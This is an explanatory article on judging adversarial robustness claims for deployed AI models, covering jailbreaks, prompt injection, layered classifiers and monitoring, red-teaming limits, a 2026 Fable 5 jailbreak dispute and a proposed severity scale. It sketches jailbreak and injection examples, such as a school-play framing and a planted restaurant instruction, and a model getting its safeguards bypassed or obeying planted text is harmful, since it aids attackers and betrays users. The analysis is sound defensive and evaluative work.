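# Evidence for the adversarial robustness of deployed AI models

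## Attacks, safeguards and what robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system stays within its intended limits when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Much of the early research dealt with image recognition, and researchers now also study the problem in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers set limits on what these models should do, such as not helping a stranger build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The measures that enforce these limits are called safeguards, and none so far works every time. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. A developer who calls a model robust is therefore claiming that it resists attacks to some degree, and that claim should be judged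 by the evidence for it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the model's own user finds a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel and has instructed it never to name the murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for help with a school play in which the detective explains the solution, and out comes the name. Here the damage is a spoiled plot. When the forbidden output is a working cyberattack, the harm falls on people outside the conversation, while the user gets exactly what he wanted. (Occasionally the user is the victim as well: GAO counts advice on self-harm among the harmful outputs.)

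In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions that make an AI agent act against its user's interests. The instructions sit in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare a dozen restaurants and book the best one for Friday. If one owner has added a line to his web page telling AI assistants to rank his restaurant first, and the assistant obeys, the user gets a worse dinner without knowing why. The same attack does much more harm when the assistant can read private mail or move money. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) lists stolen data, unauthorised access and disrupted operations among the results of prompt injection.

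*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user is malicious, from prompt injections, where a malicious third party exploits an honest user. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), attributes many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text that it should only read can work as a command. NIST uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly, calling the planted kind "indirect" and the kind the user types in "direct". Anyone reading a developer's figures should check which attacker they cover, because good results against one are little evidence of robustness against the other.

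Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much they help the attacker. A single bad answer is embarrassing for the developer but seldom helps an amateur much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are reusable approaches that reliably get detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of requests in a domain, despite the safeguards. The paper argues that a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon, for example, would need help with nearly all of the many steps. The answers would have to be reliable, because he could not check the chemistry himself, and detailed, because general knowledge would not get him through a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak would provide all of this, in effect giving him the model without its safeguards. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security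 Institute makes the same distinction in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), contrasting a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly.

### One request through a deployed system

If a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical, a system like the one Sharma and colleagues built first sends the request to an input classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. To train the classifier, its developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden categories (explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden) and had a language model generate examples of each. A system can also send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that Fable's classifiers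 flagged, and had the system tell users when this happened.

If the request gets through, it reaches the model itself. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, commonly by rewarding the kind of answers that human judges prefer. This trained refusal is the safeguard most people have encountered.

If the model answers anyway, an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. The classifier has to predict because the system cannot take back text that the user has already seen. An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss a harm that would be obvious alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses classifiers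 that read the two together. To reduce computation, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one.

The last layer of safeguards works after the conversation, sometimes long after. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that someone spreads over many requests. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators look into suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers for the company's Astra model, with trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption. OpenAI also has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. Account monitoring may well come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can shorten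 the time a jailbreak remains useful. Anthropic's stated aim is roughly the same. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people who have access to the system from making it behave harmfully. Access safeguards, such as bans, stop people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change.

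### Why the bare model is the wrong thing to test

The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. Sharma and colleagues ran a set of jailbreak attempts, kept out of the classifiers' training data, against the same model with and without classifiers. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with classifiers. Testing only the bare model would have greatly underestimated the product's robustness, and someone who read only the second figure might attribute that robustness to the model itself.

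Anthropic's releases are an even clearer example. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations such as cybersecurity teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model in two configurations. Nobody can say whether such a model is robust without specifying the configuration.

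Parts of a deployed system that nobody thinks of as safeguards can also fail. While outside testers were attacking an early version of Sharma and colleagues' system, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this bug. A reported jailbreak can also be a false alarm. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. To settle such a dispute, an outsider needs to know which model produced the text (it may have been a fallback model rather than Fable) and which safeguards were supposed to stop it.

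Layered safeguards need to be attacked together in testing, because their separate failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through. But NIST warns that detection systems are open to attack themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If one disguise fools all three layers, attacks that use it will get through far more often than the multiplication predicts.

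Models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, are an exception. An attacker can download the weights and run the model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, so the deployed system is the model alone. The attacker can also retrain it to stop refusing. Davies reports much less progress in defending models against attackers with that kind of access.

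A system that refused every request would be perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness figure is incomplete without the same system's rate of wrongly refused requests. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

### Average-case reliability and worst-case robustness

Most testing of software and AI measures average-case reliability by estimating the probability that an input drawn from ordinary traffic, $D$, causes a failure. Worst-case robustness concerns the set $A$ of all inputs an attacker could send. A system is robust in the worst case if no input in $A$, however rare or strange, causes a failure.

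Random sampling can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. A developer who draws 3,000 conversations at random and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in a thousand go wrong. This estimate does not measure robustness to an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and may need only one that works.

Developers publish both kinds of result, sometimes side by side. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, and noted that these evaluations involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. That is good evidence about how the classifiers handle direct requests. Anthropic had to run other tests to learn how they handle people who try to evade them.

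### History: from altered images to chatbots

The gap between average and worst-case performance first became famous in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They found such changes for every network they studied, usually too faint for a person to notice, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set of barely changed photographs, the network labelled every picture "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

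Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained, using only a simple linear model, why a small chosen change can do more than a large random one. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every shift moves the total in the same direction. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the total by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A digit image in these experiments has 784 pixels, so the attacker moves the total 28 times as far as random shifts typically do.

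Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to be attacked as if they were. In their test, a type of network that misread under 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of digits altered by this attack, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly disturbed digits left the error at 86% to 90%, while training on digits altered by the attack cut it to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure holds only for this attack, and an adaptive attack (one designed against the particular defence) might do better.

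Later work moved towards the attacks that now worry developers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a clear forerunner of the universal jailbreak, a single faint pattern that made a network mislabel most pictures the researchers added it to and that also worked on other networks. The idea had reached chatbots by July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented an automated search for text that would make a model comply with harmful requests in general. The text it found worked to a notable degree even on models whose inner workings the researchers could not see. The original problem with images also remains unsolved, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent paper on it.

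### What a failed attack proves

Developers look for worst-case failures by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. A working jailbreak proves that the system can be broken, but testers who find none in a month may have missed one because they lacked the skills, tools or time to find it.

Carlini and colleagues showed in June 2023 that failed attacks can be misleading evidence of robustness. They tried the best automated text attacks then available on three models. The strongest attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with some. But the attacks also failed in test cases where the researchers knew a working attack existed, because they had found it by brute force. The automated attacks were therefore too weak to distinguish a robust model from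 a fragile one, and the low success rate against Vicuna doesn't show that its safety training worked. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would come, and the universal text attack appeared the following month.

Newer and much stronger safeguards have had the same problem. For one version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no tester in their paid programme found a jailbreak that got the system to give all the target answers in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result shows that the system was hard to break, but it did not prove that no universal jailbreak existed.

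NIST adds that tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result describes the system only at the time of the test and may not hold after a new attack technique or model update. So a report of "no jailbreak found" means little without a threat model, meaning a description of who the attacker is and what access, skill, time and money they have.

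### Four kinds of evidence

Facts about the developer's effort, such as how many people work on safeguards, are the easiest to collect but the least direct evidence of robustness, because a large team can build a weak safeguard. They are still relevant. Davies found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and he credits most of the improvement to companies that invested in specific defences.

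Attack tests provide direct evidence about robustness. Developers, governments, paid outsiders and entrants in public competitions all run them. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and whether they attacked the system that the public uses.

Evidence from deployment comes from real attackers, whom no test imitates perfectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Such records show what some attackers attempt and that the company catches some of them, but not how many it missed. A month with few recorded attacks may therefore reflect either strong safeguards or poor detection.

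Mathematical proofs are the only evidence that covers inputs nobody has tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input, within a defined set of changes, can alter a model's output. That set is easy to define for tiny changes to an image's pixels, but much harder to define for everything a person might type to a chatbot.

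## Stating a robustness claim that can be tested

No test can contradict a developer who says only that a model is robust. A testable claim has five parts:

- The harm that the safeguards should prevent, described so specifically that two judges reading the same output would usually agree on whether it happened.
- The attacker, who could be anyone from a bored teenager to a military hacking unit.
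- The attacker's budget and access, meaning hours, money, number of accounts and knowledge of the defences.
- The exact version of the system, including its classifiers and any fallback model.
- The failure rate that would refute the claim.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, mixes vague and specific claims. The company wrote that its safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse in cybersecurity, which hardly any result could refute. It also wrote that government, private and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This second claim is much better because it names a kind of failure and gives some idea of the effort. But thousands of hours could mean ten experts working for months or a thousand people trying for an afternoon. The company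 also did not specify how many capabilities a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal.

Suppose the vague claim is "Fable 5 has strong safeguards against cyberattack misuse". A testable version might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

> Professional penetration testers from outside Anthropic attack Claude Fable 5 as it ran on 1 July 2026, with all its safeguards on. Each tester has 40 hours, $2,000 of usage on an ordinary paid account and a general description of the classifiers. Fewer than one in ten will find a single technique that makes the system write working exploits for at least eight of ten test vulnerabilities, all of them too hard for any other public model.

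Penetration testers are people whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Suppose the developer recruits 30 of them to test its claim that fewer than one in ten such testers could break the system. If one in ten could, the chance that all 30 would fail is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so 30 failures would be decent evidence for the claim. If the true share is below one in ten, the chance of seven or more successes is less than 3%, so that result would be good grounds for rejecting the claim. One to six successes would leave the question open. The calculation assumes that the testers work separately. If one of them shares a technique with the rest, 30 results provide little more evidence than one.

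This claim still doesn't cover a team with six months to work, or what happens after a successful tester posts the technique online and thousands of people copy it. A developer worried about copying could choose a stricter threshold, under which a single universal jailbreak refutes the claim. However, no finite amount of testing can confirm the stricter claim.

Setting out the threat model before the test results makes it harder to fit the claim to the results. Anthropic followed this order in a 2025 report on its safeguards.

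### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued over a reported jailbreak without having agreed on a robustness claim to test it against. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and notified the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that was scheduled to discuss something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day, Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

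On Friday afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Shortly after five o'clock, a follow-up letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the directive unprecedented.

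The government's account is mostly about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, whom ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) identifies as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. In his account, as summarised in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though Semafor could not say what evidence they had.

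Anthropic disputed both the account of its conduct and the danger of the jailbreak. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that a source close to the company denied it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in its statement that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, publicly known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a bypass.

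Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped with what looked like ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day and that it "is not a guardrail bypass".

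Anthropic asked for her opinion, so she is not a neutral party, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Her description of the experiment is the most detailed public one. The Amazon paper remained private during the dispute, so most people arguing about it had never seen it.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, so whether one occurred depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. Amodei told officials by phone that the bypass was not a "jailbreak" of the kind that would free the model from its guardrails, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Moussouris denied that there had been a bypass at all. In Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's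 concerns said that Fable 5 had written "proofs of concept", short programs showing that a vulnerability is real. Security teams use these programs to understand and fix flaws, but an attacker can also use one as a starting point.

By the end of the month Anthropic had a more precise position, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak, or method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor.

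The distinction is sensible, but it helps outsiders only if they know where the margin ends. After the model's return on 1 July, Anthropic published a detailed list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as low-risk. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block it.

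The list does not quite settle the Amazon case. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 once produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Read literally, that seems to fall in the high-risk category, although Anthropic calls everything in the report routine defensive work. The same code can be used to test a repair or to begin an attack, and the list has no rule for telling which. If Anthropic had published such a rule before the launch, the argument in June could have been about whether the output met it.

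### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reports that, in its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the controls.

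If anyone can get the same help from a model that is already public, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents very little harm. This comparison is a strong argument about the harm from those particular outputs.

Anthropic was judging what the researchers had obtained from Fable 5, but officials were apparently worried that the bypass might also give access to the model's other capabilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

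If Haiku 4.5 can do a task, getting a jailbroken Fable 5 to do it doesn't show whether the same technique would unlock the hard tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. A better experiment would apply the technique to Fable 5 on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't, then compare its success rate with Mythos 5's. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so any gap would measure how much the safeguards still held back. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes all use the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report.

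Two models can also produce the same output with different amounts of effort. A weaker model might find a flaw once in fifty tries after an expert has pointed it to the right file, while a stronger one finds it on the first try in a large codebase. A fair comparison requires giving both models the same number of tries and the same amount of help.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

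Officials in the mid-June talks insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Herrera and Nolan contrast this demand with the view of many AI security experts that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Axios also described jailbreak-proof models as one way out of the dispute, but noted that perfect resistance may be impossible. Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently achieve it, and argued that applying the standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new models.

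In the five-part form, the demand covers every harm, attacker and budget, with a permitted failure rate of zero, so any break refutes it.

The impossibility of perfect safeguards doesn't settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour, because someone who thinks a model is dangerous enough can conclude that nobody should release it. Anthropic had said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the general public without safeguards. It tried to make universal jailbreaks difficult to develop and relied on monitoring for the rest. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage an attacker can do before the monitoring works, and neither side published an estimate of that.

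The government eventually accepted safeguards that were less than perfect. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that Commerce's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

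The 99% figure is a useful case for applying the five-part form. It identifies the system, at least roughly, and the harm is whatever the Amazon report described. But the attacker in this claim only repeats a known technique, so the figure doesn't cover someone who notices the block and tries a variation. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders.

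Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His post gave no threshold that other developers could aim for. The White House has since set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, but AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies will see the details. A developer outside that group still cannot know what sort of jailbreak would get its model withdrawn.

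### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposes to fill the gap with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
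| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort separates the technique from a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

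The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. There is a mathematical reason for such a rule, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. If each point multiplies the risk by some factor $k$, a jailbreak with $s$ points carries a risk proportional to $k^s$. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing should carry zero risk, but $k^s$ is never zero for a finite $s$, so the scale needs a separate rule.

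Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the capability gain over existing tools would have been large and the jailbreak serious. Today the gain from the same discovery would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

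Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak, which took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, would also score zero for capability gain. It would therefore start at CJS-0 unless an assessor chose to raise its rating.

The draft compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, including comparable public models. This is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on who chooses those models and decides how many tries and how much expert help they get. The baseline also rises with every release, including the developer's own. Five of the eight models that matched the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report were Anthropic's. If each new model goes only slightly beyond the last, each jailbreak can score low even while the total help available to attackers grows a lot. Scoring every jailbreak a second time against a fixed baseline, such as the public tools of January 2026,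 would make that growth visible.

A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on the discoverability axis, even though someone else could find the same technique independently. Publishing the technique then raises the score, although the safeguard is as weak as before. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with established systems for rating software flaws, including CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood of exploitation in one number, so anyone using it should ask for the four separate scores.

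A developer is in the best position to score its own jailbreaks quickly, because it has the logs and can run the same request through the model without safeguards. It also has an obvious interest in a low score, and in June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The floor prevents anyone from lowering a score afterwards, but a developer that finds zero capability gain never has to calculate the rest, so it has the most to gain from being lenient on that axis.

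Other judges have interests too. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and a partner in drafting the scale, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the same administration over military use of its models. It is probably best for the developer to give a provisional score at once, so that repairs can begin, and for an outside assessor with the same evidence to score the jailbreak again. Both should publish their baseline: which models they compared, how many attempts each had and who judged the results.

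A low severity score is not evidence of robustness. A CJS-0 jailbreak may still show that a classifier mislabels a whole category of requests, which would matter a great deal once the classifier is used with a more capable model.

### What a claimed break must show

After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disputed a jailbreak claim by a hacker who calls himself "Pliny the Liberator". He had announced on X that he had "liberated" the model and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. According to SecurityWeek, he published several screenshots and what he presented as Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. SecurityWeek mentions no complete logs or independent reproduction.

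Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only bypassed the model's own conversational refusals, which does not affect the separate classifiers. It also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

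The system prompt is the easiest part to judge. Even if it is genuine, it doesn't show that a safeguard failed, and Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. The screenshots are harder to judge because they are weak evidence of whether Fable 5 or its fallback model wrote the text, and they don't show how many attempts failed first.

A claimed break should therefore come with the date, the product, the model version and a complete log that the developer can match to its own records. Someone else should be able to repeat it and report how many attempts succeed and fail. The same request should fail without the jailbreak technique, because otherwise there was no safeguard to get past. An expert should check that the output is correct and falls within the harm named in the robustness claim, since a confident but useless recipe for an explosive is little evidence of a break. A claim of a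 universal jailbreak also needs results across a set of tasks that someone other than the claimant chose.

Very little of this has to be public. Posting a working jailbreak with its output would help attackers, so a claimant can reasonably post only screenshots on social media, as long as the full record goes to the developer and an independent assessor. Moussouris's reading of the Amazon paper was an improvised version of this arrangement, but it was weaker because one party to the dispute had picked the reader.

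A developer's denial that a jailbreak occurred also needs evidence. SecurityWeek's account of Anthropic's reply doesn't identify which outputs came from another model or how the company established this. A search of usage records can also miss any jailbreak that evaded the monitoring. The reply counts something as a jailbreak only if it gives meaningful help with a grave harm. That is much stricter than the definition Anthropic used on 30 June, when it counted bypasses within the safety margin as minor jailbreaks. Either definition is usable if the developer commits to it before the attacks begin. A developer who chooses between them afterwards can classify almost any jailbreak as something else.

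## What the size of a safety team can and cannot show

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it gave a reason to trust the safeguards that was based on staffing rather than test results. It wrote that in the month before launch it had moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Critics of the industry, conversely, infer weak safety from small safety teams.

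A large safety team does not guarantee a robust model. When a developer cites the size of its team as evidence of robustness, it is arguing roughly that having many safety staff means a lot of work goes into safeguards, that this work removes most of the weaknesses, and that the model therefore resists determined attackers. Each of these steps can fail.

### Counting the people

The word "safety" covers several jobs at an AI company. Alignment researchers study how to give models the right goals, policy staff write usage rules, moderators review what users do, and red-teamers attack the system. A hundred alignment researchers may do excellent work without making the company's classifiers any harder to fool.

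The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies on safety, came close to collecting the right figure in the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety research teams, with immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention, separated from longer-term research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without numbers, and the published survey has no answer from Google DeepMind to this question. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, none named for jailbreak defence. It clearly has people who do that work, since it runs classifiers, so a headcount for those eight might have missed them.

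In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) concluded from what she calls a rough estimate that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at four companies, or 3.4%, and notes that nobody has defined what the number measures.

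| Developer | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 (Olson's estimate, via Mentat) | People working full-time on safety, with no further definition |
| xAI | Two or three (same estimate) | The same |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 170 together, by subtraction | The same |
| Z.ai | "10+" (its own survey answer) | Technical staff in a centre for product safety, including jailbreak prevention |
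| Meta | None | It names teams only |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None | They did not return the survey |

No comparable figures exist for 2025 or 2026 on how many people at any two of these companies defend deployed models against attack. In 2025, some outsiders estimated headcounts from published research, but this method misses people who spend only part of their time on safety and those whose work the company keeps private.

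A safety team's share of staff is even harder to interpret than its size. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though the safety team is the same size and no safeguard has changed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. But job openings are a poor substitute for headcount because, as Epoch AI points out, 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet.

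Team names go out of date quickly. In its survey answer, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and put Preparedness, the group that assessed catastrophic risks, at the top of its list. By mid-August, Saachi Jain was head of safety, and the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied the company had disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for each risk area, all of whom answer to Jain. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, and an outsider cannot tell from either whether fewer people now do the work.

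A promise of future resources is weaker evidence than a headcount. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team when it announced the team in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024, as TNW recounts in a report on Heidecke's departure.

### From effort to resistance

Even if everyone on a safety team works on safeguards, an attacker needs only one weakness that they missed. Suppose a new safeguard has 100 weaknesses, and the developer's team has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. On average, ten will remain. If the company doubles the team, and the new half is just as good and searches independently, the chance of missing any particular weakness falls from 10% to 1%, so on average only one remains. But the chance that none remains is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so nearly two times in three an attacker would still have at least one weakness to find.

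The second half of the larger team would probably find fewer new weaknesses than this example implies, because colleagues who share tools and assumptions tend to miss the same things. On the other hand, a weakness that both halves miss is likely to be harder for attackers to find as well. Extra staff can therefore make attacks a good deal harder, but only attack tests can measure how much harder.

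### What doubling the Fable 5 team supports

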